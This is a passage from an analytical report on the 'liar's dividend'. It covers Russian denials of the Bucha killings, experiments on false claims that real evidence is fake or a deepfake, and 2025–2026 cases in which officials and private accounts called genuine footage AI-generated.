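Mihayloff's article gives 11:57 GMT as the time of the supposed 1 April picture. The sun was then in the south-west, at about 217 degrees, so shadows would have pointed north-east. In the picture they point north-north-west.

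The image was missing from Maxar's catalogue search because a filter excluded pictures taken at too slanting an angle. When Strick changed the filter, the image appeared.

Peskov was right that Maxar does a lot of business with the American military, and that would be a serious objection if Maxar were the only source. But another company, Planet, photographed the street on 21 March, and its picture shows the same pattern. Britain's defence ministry counted at least eight bodies in it. Planet is also American, and Britain was arming Ukraine, so a suspicious reader might see all three as on Ukraine's side. That is harder to say of Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, which published drone videos recorded from 23 to 30 March that show bodies on the street. According to Myth Detector, Bellingcat could check the dates of the recordings against a house that was intact at first and in ruins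 by 27 March. Faking the evidence would have required control of all these sources and the mayor.

### Who killed them

The satellite images show when the bodies appeared, but not who killed the people. The *Times* said that the causes of death were unclear, since some of the bodies lay beside what looked like an impact crater. This evidence therefore did not rule out Mihayloff's claim about Ukrainian shelling.

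OHCHR's investigators first visited Bucha on 9 April 2022 and returned eleven times by October. They interviewed survivors and relatives and checked their accounts against forensic reports, photographs and court papers. Their standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", as in the OPCW's 2023 report on Douma. By the end of October they had documented 73 killings of civilians in the town, all of which they attributed to Russian forces, and were checking 105 more. Gunfire had killed at least 14 civilians on one 150-metre stretch of Yablunska Street. The police had recovered 422 bodies in Bucha by September. Not every death was a murder, and OHCHR found that across the wider region hundreds of people had died in the fighting or of natural causes.

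The evidence in many of the cases doesn't depend on pictures. On 7 March soldiers searched the home of a 27-year-old man and found phone messages about Russian troop movements and a camouflage uniform, which his mother said had belonged to her late husband. She saw him in custody the next morning with an injured hand. On 31 March, the day after the troops left, his body, with a gunshot wound, was found in the basement of the house where they had held him. OHCHR found no sign that Russia had begun to investigate its soldiers.

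### "Bucha" as a label

Within months, Russian commentators were using Bucha's name to dismiss other events. The European Commission notes that when missiles hit a shopping centre in Kremenchuk in June 2022, pro-Kremlin media called it a "provocation similar to Bucha". In September, after Ukrainian forces found mass graves near the recaptured city of Izyum, pro-Kremlin media called the discovery "Bucha 2.0". People who use the label don't have to invent a new explanation, but it works only on those who already accept that Bucha was staged.

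Russia's account was still changing four years later. On 17 September 2026 the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that Ukraine was passing off dead fighters of its Azov unit as civilians, according to Москва 24's *Захарова заявила, что Киев выдает за якобы погибших мирных жителей в Буче* (2026). Eight days later Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov gave the UN secretary-general a report entitled "Heirs of Goebbels", by a body that calls itself the International Public Tribunal (Российская газета's *Лавров передал Гутерришу доклад о событиях в Буче* (2026)). He demanded a thorough UN investigation, according to *Russia's Lavrov Hands UN Chief Report About Provocation in Bucha* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik, though the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) had reported on the killings in 2022. The next day he asked journalists why nobody had looked for official information on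 the names of the dead, as Казаков (2026) reports in *Лавров воззвал к гордости журналистов, чтобы они расследовали провокацию в Буче*. OHCHR had based its cases on interviews with people who knew the victims, among them the mother of the man in the basement, though families are entitled to want a full public list.

### A fast answer and an unknown audience

The *Times* answered the main Russian claim within a day. After MH17, the official finding on the weapon took fifteen months and the criminal verdict more than eight years, partly because in 2014 governments held the best radar and satellite records and did not release all of them, whereas in Bucha private companies held the images and journalists could visit the street. The questions also differed in difficulty. Investigators can tell from two pictures when a body appeared, but OHCHR needed eight months to publish findings on who had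 killed whom.

The quick rebuttal did not end the claim. Emerging Europe's *False news proliferates despite clear evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine* describes people still sharing doubts about Bucha after independent investigators had answered them. It is much harder to tell who believed these posts. RT's Spanish page, which had 18 million followers, published more than a dozen posts on Bucha, but some followers may never have seen one. On the Russian network VKontakte, a separatist politician's wife wrote that Russian soldiers had treated the townspeople "with love", and her post drew more than 25,000 views. The novelist Dmitry Glukhovsky reposted a speech by Ukraine's president condemning the atrocities, and his post drew more than 22,000 views. DFRLab found that accounts denying Russian responsibility dominated the discussion on VKontakte. But Russian federal investigators had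 announced in early April that they would pursue people who blamed the army for the killings, so Russians who doubted the official account had good reason to keep quiet, online or in a survey.

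## Experiments on whether calling real evidence fake pays off

Posts about Bucha could not show how many people believed the denials. Experiments avoid part of this problem because researchers choose at random who hears a false denial, so any difference between the groups' answers is likely due to the denial. But nearly all of these experiments concern politicians in scandals much less serious than a massacre.

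### Five experiments with American politicians

Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments in 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians who were no longer active, two Democrats and two Republicans. In two experiments, some participants watched a video of the remark and others read a transcript. In the other three, everyone read text. Some participants then read a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation or, if they had seen the video, as a deepfake. The researchers wrote these statements and told participants so at the end.

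The statements came in two versions. In one, the politician appealed to uncertainty by saying that it is hard to know what is true these days. This version was partly modeled on remarks by Bashar al-Assad, who dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days", and Alfonso Dastis, Spain's foreign minister, who responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 by saying that he had seen fake photos. In the other version, the politician rallied supporters by blaming opponents and the media.

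Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. Among those who had read about the scandal, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the rallying statement raised it by 0.21, pooled across four experiments. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the ranking past about eight in every hundred respondents. In one experiment, 44 per cent of readers said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent when the politician made a false claim. Supporters of the other party also became less hostile, typically moving from strongly opposing the politician to opposing them.

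Denial worked less well against video than against text. Three of the four video tests produced no reliable gain in support, while the rallying statement in November 2022 raised it by 0.14 standard deviations. These results fit the probability model, which predicts that denial will do less damage to evidence that people think is hard to fake. But part of the difference may come from the wording. Readers saw a politician deny a story, while viewers saw him allege that somebody had made a deepfake, a bolder and perhaps less believable claim.

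The model also predicts that the gap will narrow as people become familiar with AI video. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent between February 2021 and November 2022, and a gain against video did appear. But that gain came from the rallying statement, in a survey taken just after national elections, when partisan feeling was strong. The appeal to uncertainty, which should benefit most from familiarity with deepfakes, still gained nothing against video.

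**Support for the politician rose more clearly than belief in the scandal fell.** Three of the experiments showed no effect on belief. The last one asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44 per cent believed it after silence, 36 per cent after the appeal to uncertainty and 35 per cent after the rallying statement. More people also chose the middle answer. The supplement to *The Liar's Dividend* reports that, oddly, participants in the second experiment who accepted the politician's claim that the story was false were no less likely to believe the scandal itself. Some may have been expressing sympathy rather than a belief, and some may not have been paying attention. In the four experiments that used one commercial survey panel, at most 44 per cent of participants passed both attention checks, although the effects were at least as strong among those who did.

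The false claims did not change trust in the media compared with silence. Trust had little room to fall, since only 23 to 33 per cent of participants who heard no denial said they trusted the media.

In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues ran an experiment that is especially relevant to what AI adds. They compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal worked better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but better than the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is therefore little sign here that talk of fakes works much better than a plain denial. The researchers also note that plain denials themselves may work better now than they once did.

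The often-quoted finding that fact-checking cancels the dividend comes from the second of these five experiments. After the appeal to uncertainty, some participants also read a short statement, attributed to a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, confirming that the politician had made the remark. Their support fell back to the level found when the politician stayed silent. But the false claim had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that experiment, a gain of borderline significance, so there was little for the fact-check to remove. The experiment also used only text, and participants saw no reply to the fact-check, whereas a government with its own broadcaster can always reply.

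Correcting what people believe may not restore their opinion of a politician either. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people, some of whom watched an altered video of Nancy Pelosi appearing to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. Such videos damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake.

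### A larger effect in Germany

A much smaller experiment found a much larger effect, and found it with video. In early 2024 Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, mostly students in their twenties, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the video a deepfake, and half read an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology.

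The two sets of results conflict, probably because the studies used different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared false claims about video with silence, while the German study by Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology. An apology hurts the politician in a way that silence might not, because it confirms that the politician was drunk. The German design therefore cannot separate the benefit of lying from the harm of apologizing. Grohmann and colleagues chose the apology because, before deepfakes, politicians could hardly deny what a video showed.

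The comparison can't explain the whole difference between the results, because the American study also included an apology, though only in response to text. The false claim beat the apology by a tenth of a standard deviation there and by about one standard deviation in the German study. The questions also differed. Germans rated qualities such as competence and reliability, which drunkenness at work damages directly. Americans said whether they would support someone who had made an offensive remark, and party loyalty limits how far those answers can move.

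Grohmann and colleagues also point to familiarity, since people tend to accept what they have seen before and participants had found half of the American clips somewhat familiar. The Germans knew neither the politicians nor the footage, and they had nothing at stake. This makes it harder to judge a campaign about a foreign war, because most people abroad are in much the same position when they first see a clip from an unfamiliar town.

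The remaining explanation is that people had become more suspicious of video by 2024, after several years of news about deepfakes in wars and elections. The ratings for one of the two politicians support this. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided, participants gave his footage an average of 4.1 even after he had supposedly admitted it was real and apologised, and 5.2 after the deepfake claim. However, the questionnaire may have encouraged suspicion by defining deepfakes immediately before asking for the ratings.

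People also doubted real videos before the German experiment. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the clip showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. The team surveyed 5,724 Americans in the autumn of 2020, before most people could make an AI video, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports that participants in a Utah Valley University study recognised real videos as authentic only half the time, and that almost 60 per cent of those who saw a deepfake thought it was real. People who can't tell real videos from deepfakes have little reason to reject a false claim that a real video is fake.

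To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to compare how people react to the same unfamiliar clip when it is followed by silence, a plain denial, an apology or a deepfake claim, and repeat the test as the technology spreads. Neither team did this. The German result is good evidence that a false claim about video can help the person who makes it, but a study of 182 people does not give a reliable estimate of how much.

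Only about a sixth of the German gain in support came from people believing the video was manipulated. The rest may have come from the contrast between a politician who fought back and one who admitted being drunk. So in both countries, the liar gained more support than his effect on belief explains.

### When a supposed fact-checker calls the video fake

States rarely rely on the accused official's word alone. The Russian channel WarOnFakes presented its claims about Bucha as fact-checks, and *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) tested that format on 788 Dutch adults. All watched a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, a senior EU official, speaking about the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. Some then read a fabricated fact-check that either called his claims inaccurate or called the video a deepfake made by "the climate lobby". Some read it immediately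 and others three days later.

The deepfake accusation and the accusation of error made the real video less credible by similar amounts, even though participants found the deepfake accusation less believable. The damage was still there after three days. In a pilot with 108 people, credibility fell by a little over half a point on a seven-point scale. An accusation can therefore serve a campaign that only wants to create doubt, even if people don't fully believe it.

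The damage did not extend to support for the Green Deal, so participants could doubt the video and keep their opinion of the policy. The evidence for the damage is also limited, because the three comparison groups that saw the same video without a fact-check in the first round differed in their ratings. The deepfake group's ratings were reliably lower than those of only two of these groups.

The false fact-checks did the most harm among people who thought climate change was urgent, the viewers most inclined to agree with Timmermans. Motivated reasoning would predict the opposite. Hameleers and Marquart suggest that people who care about an issue also care about getting the facts right, so they take corrections seriously. If so, a false fact-check works well on an accuser's most conscientious supporters.

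### Warnings that make people doubt real footage

A denial targets one piece of evidence, but a warning about fakes, even a well-meant one, can lower belief in all evidence. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two experiments in 2020. In one, they filmed an actor playing an invented politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and made a deepfake of the same speech. Half of the 1,396 participants saw a warning above the clip that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

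The warning made participants more inclined to call both videos deepfakes, by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale for the fake and 0.73 points for the real one, so it did not help them tell the two apart. The model predicts that warnings will reduce belief even among people who have not taken a side. An invented politician is a good test of this because nobody could already be loyal to him, and viewers disagreed about which party he belonged to.

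In the other experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched real footage from 2002 in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24 to 35 per cent and lowered the share who chose the neutral answer, so it persuaded some people that the clip was fake rather than only making them unsure. Participants who had seen the warning were also 14 percentage points less likely to answer "true" when asked whether Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

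Ternovski and colleagues caution that their warning was alarmist and sat directly above the video. In ordinary life, people might see a video months after hearing about deepfakes, and the study did not measure how fast the warning's effect fades. They also leave open whether better training could teach people to tell real from fake without making them doubt real videos.

Hoes, Aitken and Zhang found a similar side effect when they tested other well-meant measures, namely fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation. All three reduced belief in false information but also made factual information less credible. In the American experiment, by contrast, fact-checking appeared to help the truth.

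People may respond to general suspicion by changing where they get their news. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, reports an experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Some online readers looked at three pairs of pictures and guessed which picture in each pair was AI-made, according to the registered plan, Campante's *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025). The task lowered trust in news, including the newspaper itself, by 0.1 standard deviations. But daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5 per cent immediately afterwards, and after five months subscribers given the task were about a third less likely to have left.

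Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which a reliable source becomes more valuable as fakes multiply, even to readers who trust it less than before. That is encouraging where people can choose a reliable newspaper. Where the state owns the main broadcasters, viewers looking for a source to rely on may choose the one that issued the denial. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because everyone in it already used a respected independent paper.

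### How far the results apply to atrocities

None of these experiments showed people a government's denial or footage of a killing. Their tests with text are still close to the real situation, because most people learn of an atrocity partly from written reports by journalists, UN investigators or human rights groups, like the one Assad dismissed. False claims worked most dependably against text.

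Participants in the experiments saw a single clip or transcript, much less evidence than was available in the real cases. Schiff and colleagues also removed the news outlet's branding so that it would not affect the comparison. The evidence on Bucha came from many unconnected sources, which should make a denial less convincing, so the experiments probably overstate the effect of one false claim on someone who knows the whole record. Their estimates may be about right for someone who sees one clip on a phone with the ministry's reply beneath it.

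The experiments provide little evidence about repeated denials because each participant read a denial only once. Grohmann and colleagues leave open whether repeating the claim helps the liar more or eventually hurts them. Familiarity makes statements seem truer, which favours a government that can repeat its denials for years.

Nobody in these studies read several incompatible denials, as the audience of a doubt campaign does. In a simple test, researchers could give one group a single false explanation and another group four that contradict one another, then ask both who was responsible and whether anyone can know. If the second group blamed the accused more but was also more likely to say that nobody can know, the contradictory denials would be increasing confusion while making the campaign less credible.

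Control of the media could make denial either stronger or irrelevant. The participants had all seen the evidence before they read the denial, and they could answer freely. A viewer of state television may hear only the denial, and so have no belief in the evidence for it to weaken. Hameleers and Marquart chose the Netherlands because trust in the media is relatively high there, which should make it harder for disinformation to succeed. Foreign audiences know that a ministry accused of murder has an interest in denying it, but this protects them less than one might hope, since the American politicians had an equally plain interest in their denials and supporters of the rival party still softened toward them.

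In a war, many people have already taken a side. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* examines the 106 most liked comments under a March 2024 post that carried a fake recording, made with AI, of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, ordering an attack on civilians. Most commenters distrusted the recording, but mainly because the accompanying story did not suit their politics, and some believed the recording while rejecting the story. Those who distrusted it for political reasons would probably reject a genuine recording too, with or without an official denial. But popular comments come from the most committed users, and undecided readers seldom write them.

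The experiments also measured opinions, whereas a government accused of atrocities may care more about what institutions do, such as delaying a vote or holding another year of expert hearings. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a study of evidence before the International Criminal Court, argues that a commander who calls a video AI-made can gain without convincing the judges, because the claim may slow the case, force a costly dispute between experts or lead the judges to give the recording less weight.

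## Governments and others calling real footage AI-generated, 2025 and 2026

Researchers wrote the false denials used in the experiments. Officials have since made false denials of their own, and on 2 September 2025 two governments called real footage AI-generated.

Reporters asked President Trump about a viral video of somebody throwing something out of an upper window of the White House. His press staff had already indicated that it was real, but he answered, "No, that's probably AI." He added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI", according to Sentinel Colorado's *Artificial intelligence, apparently, is the new “fake news”*, an Associated Press story. Fortune (2025) reports that several officials confirmed the video. The video was minor and Trump may have been joking in his second remark, but he was describing the liar's dividend.

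Trump also posted a video that day of an American strike on a boat in the southern Caribbean, which he said had killed eleven drug-running terrorists. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that the video was AI-generated. NewsNation's *Venezuelan official questions validity of recent US strike, citing AI* reports that he posted a conversation with Google's chatbot Gemini as evidence. By the next day, Reuters had run the video through a detection tool, which showed no evidence of manipulation, and said it was still checking (Reuters script, carried by Atlas News, 2025). Airwars, which records civilian deaths in conflicts, lists the incident with both the minister's claim and the Reuters check.

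Better confirmation came from relatives and friends, who identified Venezuelan men killed in the strike, according to Guardian Media, a news company in Trinidad and Tobago. It also quoted a cybersecurity expert, Daren Dhoray, who warned that software might flag a real video as AI-generated if someone had passed it through an AI tool, and that outsiders had no original file to compare it with. The American government could have settled the question by releasing the original. When Trump published footage of another strike on 15 September, Reuters could not tell whether anyone had manipulated it, because part of the picture was blurred, according to Atlas News' *Trump says US struck another Venezuelan drug vessel, killing three*.

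The Venezuelan case is an unusual example of the liar's dividend because the government that did the killing wanted people to believe the footage. Ñáñez also disputed the best-supported part of the American account, that a strike took place. Film of an exploding boat can show that, but it can't show what the boat carried or whom the crew worked for, and the American justification depended on those two claims.

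An official who consults a chatbot can present his accusation as a neutral opinion, much as Russian ministries did with WarOnFakes. Some of the tools he might consult are worthless. The Star's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026), an AFP investigation, describes text detectors that flagged every human-written sample AFP gave them as AI-generated, including passages from a 1916 Hungarian classic. Two of them appeared to work without an internet connection, which suggests their results were scripted. AFP cited a claim by pro-government influencers in Hungary as an example of how people can use such tools to discredit others.

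### France and Russia

On 25 May 2025, AP filmed President Emmanuel Macron at the door of his plane in Hanoi as his wife appeared to push him in the face with both hands. Before anyone had verified the video, a senior adviser suggested to reporters that it might be AI-generated, according to a French journalist quoted in RTÉ's *In the age of AI, is doubt becoming a political strategy?*. The Élysée, the president's office, acknowledged within about a day that the footage was genuine, but only after AP had published it in full.

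Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher at Cornell University, told the Irish broadcaster that she did not know whether the president's staff were covering up or had assumed the scene was a deepfake. They had reason to expect another fake, because a few weeks earlier a false story had accused Macron of handling a bag of cocaine at a diplomatic meeting. Reporters who hear a mistaken claim like this cannot tell whether it was an honest mistake.

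Macron made a broader claim in October 2026, after riots in France on the 17th. Speaking in Doha four days later, he accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated imagery and false narratives about the unrest, but did not say which images he meant, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a commentary that cites AFP. Fakes may well have been circulating, but nobody can check his accusation without knowing which images he meant. The experiments with general warnings suggest that it could also reduce belief in genuine footage of the riots.

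Russian officials twice accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, of faking videos in the late summer of 2026. RIA Novosti's *Минобороны прокомментировало фейковое видео Зеленского цитатой из "Брата-2"* (2026) reported that on 27 August the defence ministry responded to a video showing him near Zaporizhzhia, a city close to the front, by quoting a line about strength lying in truth from the Russian film *Brother 2*. On 1 September the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said he was deceiving Ukrainians with footage shot in front of a green screen, according to the Russian news site Life.ru (2026). Green screens, which let film-makers replace the background behind a speaker, are decades older than generative AI.

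Neither video seems to have been independently checked, so neither counts as a case of a government calling real footage fake. Zakharova could be right, since a wartime president has good reasons to hide his location. Russia's use of the word "fake" is well documented, but these two accusations are weak evidence that it has adopted the AI label.

### Footage from Gaza and Iran

Private accounts called real footage AI-generated in two of the best documented wartime cases. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians queuing and cheering for food at a site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a US- and Israeli-backed aid operation outside the UN. Social media users said the video was AI-generated. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, found no sign of that, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment,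 an American think tank.

The users had good reason to distrust the foundation. Alimardani and Rigot describe the video as propaganda meant to suggest that Palestinians welcomed an operation at whose sites people had died seeking food. But, as with the boat video, the critics challenged the footage's authenticity when they could have challenged the conclusion its publishers drew from it.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said it killed around 170 people, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Alimardani and Rigot attribute the strike to the United States. On 2 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated.

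In India, a spokesperson for the opposition Congress party shared the same photograph on 3 March. Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer and influencer who supports the governing BJP, replied that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. He made the same claim about a second picture of the site on 4 March. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News traced the first photograph to Araghchi's post and used Google Maps to geolocate the burial site to Minab's cemetery. By then, Jha's reply had more than 600,000 views and his claim had circulated for at least a day.

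The photograph could not have been both AI-generated and taken in Indonesia. These incompatible denials seem to have come from unconnected people with different motives, though a government's audience might recognise such a pair as the mark of a doubt campaign. Other users said that video of crowds outside the wrecked school showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, but DW found that the footage was authentic. In New Lines Magazine, an investigator described his work on a video of the scene. He began by searching for earlier copies of its frames, which should quickly expose recycled footage.

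These checks establish that the pictures show Minab, but not how many people died or who fired. Viewers who doubted that the pictures showed Minab had no reason to consider those other questions.

### Fakes that discredit real records of the same event

When the Iranian state crushed protests in January 2026, people there had great difficulty recording it. Alimardani and Rigot describe photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz that show only the ground, because anyone who raised a phone higher risked attracting attention. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. The photographs from Shiraz show almost nothing that could be used to geolocate them, so a government that has long called evidence of its violence a foreign fabrication can easily dismiss them.

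In April Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the January killings. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify and the British fact-checkers at Full Fact debunked it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the exposed fake helped the Iranian government present all records of the killings as suspect. They name no official who cited it, so this is an inference, although WarOnFakes had already shown how a propagandist can use exposed fakes. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, an Iranian group, has compiled a 1,350-page record of the crackdown that names people. A fake image does much less damage to such a record, because a sceptic can check each name separately.

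A fake can do this damage even when nobody intends it. Full Fact found that a widely shared picture of the Minab burials was AI-generated, unlike the photographs from Iranian state media. The earliest account it found sharing the picture had described it as AI-generated, but others passed it on as real. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people film abuses and defend their recordings, describes a similar pattern with protests, in which someone makes a meme, others share it as real, and sceptics then conclude that the protest never happened. Its director, Sam Gregory, adds in an interview there that using AI to make a real image clearer can cause a detector to flag it.

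Duke (2026), in *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand*, examined a clip that its poster called "AI enhanced", but the software had added a muzzle flash, smoke and sparks to real footage from Minneapolis. The additions made it look as if a gun that agents had taken from Alex Pretti went off just before they shot him dead. A viewer who learns that the misfire is artificial might also reject the real recording of his death.

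Some people make fakes to discredit real pictures. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a picture of an injured man at Gaza's al-Shifa hospital, then circulated it as proof that images of Palestinian victims were artificial. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the altered version kept circulating. In the summer of 2026, posts in several languages used AI-generated images to claim that photographers had waited on rooftops to catch a strike on the Pechersk Lavra, a famous monastery in Kyiv, according to Euronews' *AI images falsely claim Kyiv monastery strike was staged* (2026). People who allege staging can now generate pictures of it, rather than relying on details in real footage such as the raindrop on a windscreen cited after Bucha.

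In the probability model, all these fakes raise f, the probability a viewer assigns to a successful forgery, and she may raise it most for the event they supposedly show. How far she should raise it depends on where the genuine material came from. The fake picture of Tehran has no bearing on a photograph that a witness in Shiraz sent directly to WITNESS, but it would matter much more if both had come through the same channel. Fake and genuine pictures shared a channel when an Iranian agency, SalamPix, supplied AI-manipulated pictures that reached the magazine *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster RTL through respected photo agencies. DW reports that many agencies then blocked SalamPix, so any genuine pictures it had would have been blocked too.

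### When earlier lies make people doubt the truth

During the Israeli attacks of June 2025, some Iranians did not believe that the strikes were killing civilians. Alimardani and Rigot explain that, after decades of official lies, these Iranians assumed the government was inventing or inflating the deaths until they saw the consequences themselves. Many also distrusted Israel's warnings to leave parts of Tehran. Some warnings described the area vaguely or wrongly, and some arrived in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. AI-generated alerts and spoofed official messages circulated at the same time.

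These people reasoned much as they should under the model, giving little weight to a message that its sender might issue whether or not it was true. But a family should need much less certainty to leave a building than a parliament needs to punish a government, so even a doubtful warning can be worth obeying. Alimardani and Rigot's account is based on Iranians' experiences, not a survey, so it can't show how many people stayed because they disbelieved a warning and how many stayed because they had nowhere to go.

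Governments and their media keep giving people new reasons for distrust by publishing fakes. In June 2025, Iranian news outlets including Fars and Nour News published a video of Tel Aviv "before and after the war" in which nearly all the footage was AI-generated, according to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers. State television showed a picture of a supposedly downed Israeli F-35 that EDMO also judged to be AI-generated. When Araghchi posted a photograph of the graves at Minab less than nine months later, people unfamiliar with the case had some reason to hesitate before believing it. Nobody has shown, however, that the accounts that called his photograph AI-generated had the fake jet in mind.

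The American government has also posted altered and AI-generated images. In January 2026 the White House posted a realistic picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, altered to show her in tears after her arrest, although the homeland security secretary's account had posted the original, according to Fortune (2026). In August Trump posted an AI-generated video of an American attack on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil port, which no authority had confirmed, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island* (2026). Eleven months earlier he had asked the public to accept his video of the boat strike. Venezuelan officials will have a better argument for doubting his next strike video than Ñáñez had for doubting that one.

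In November 2026, the *Financial Times* found that Russian military units had faked the capture of Ukrainian towns they did not control, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). Ten weeks earlier, Zakharova had accused Zelensky of faking footage with a green screen.

### An accusation open to everyone

Alimardani and Rigot argue that states once had to control the evidence to cast doubt on a crime. During the war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022, the Ethiopian government cut communications, probably to hide atrocities. Now anyone with a social media account can cause similar doubt by posting something synthetic or calling real evidence fake.

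People on every side have called real images and recordings fake. Saeed Ismail, a displaced man from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family, spent hours arguing that he was real. Users of the social network Bluesky had mistaken the garbled English embroidered on his blanket, which is common on cheap textiles, for a flaw in an AI image. Many people dismissed a video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a coffee shop as a deepfake, although the available evidence confirmed it was real, according to WITNESS (2026). In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate said that a genuine recording of his own campaign speech was doctored. Five days into the Iran war, EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reported that real images were being wrongly flagged as false.

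Private citizens passed on most of the competing stories about MH17, but now they seem to start denials as well. A government may benefit from their suspicion without issuing a statement, or be harmed by it, as Iran's was over Minab. Most of these people are probably mistaken rather than lying, and some have no political aim. Gregory points to channels that post invented conflict footage for advertising money and attention.

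Alimardani and Rigot perhaps go too far when they say that centralised control is no longer necessary. Accusations of fakery can only cast doubt on evidence that exists, and the searches at Iranian checkpoints, the shutdowns and the fear of being caught with a phone kept some evidence of the January killings from existing.

### How often disputed recordings prove genuine

WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders with forensic experts who examine suspicious recordings. In a May 2026 submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, WITNESS said that about one-third of the force's cases involved authentic media that political actors or confused audiences had falsely labelled as AI-generated. Gregory had also put the share at a third in March, but he described all those cases as people exploiting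 the liar's dividend or plausible deniability. The May wording is more careful and implies that deliberate lies make up less than a third of the cases.

The sample is small and far from random. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* drew on more than 40 cases from around the world, and says that 36 per cent of those the force analysed gave no reliable result, because of poor quality or unrepresentative training data. Reporters send in important recordings whose authenticity they could not determine themselves. The one-third is a share of every case the force received, including suspected fakes that nobody had wrongly denied, so the genuine share must be higher among the cases the experts settled.

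In December 2025, two members of its staff, Wojciak and anlen (2025), wrote in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that mislabelling of authentic content was rising even faster than AI manipulation, but they gave no figures. Their cases help explain the errors. A detection tool flagged a video from a legal proceeding against Georgian protesters as AI because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle on it. Human experts recognised this as ordinary editing. Wojciak and anlen say that showing content is authentic is far harder than finding a fake, because it takes deeper technical analysis and local knowledge.

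Nearly all the genuine recordings in this section were verified, so they are weak evidence of how denials usually end. Fact-checkers can publish a correction only after disproving a claim, and when a denial succeeds, an editor may drop the recording and no story appears. Coverage also favors prominent officials, so a president's passing remark about a window is reported worldwide, while a district official's denial may not be reported outside his province. Officials also correctly identify fakes, and nobody counts how often. The total number of false denials is therefore unknown, as is their share of all official claims that something is AI-generated.

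In a July 2025 talk, covered in Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?*, Gregory described three disputed cases that give some idea of what the published ones miss. In the first, a recording of a politician calling a voter gullible and encouraging lying proved real. In the second, recordings that a politician had dismissed as AI-made also proved real. The third was a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for bombing civilians, and the experts could not establish whether it was real.

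## What AI has changed in the production and persuasiveness of state propaganda

An official can dismiss a recording as AI-generated without using AI. But states also use AI to write articles, run fake accounts and make pictures, and researchers have measured some of what they gain. The best measurements come from research on a Russian-linked website whose operators began using a language model (software that writes text on request) in September 2023.

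### A propaganda site before and after AI

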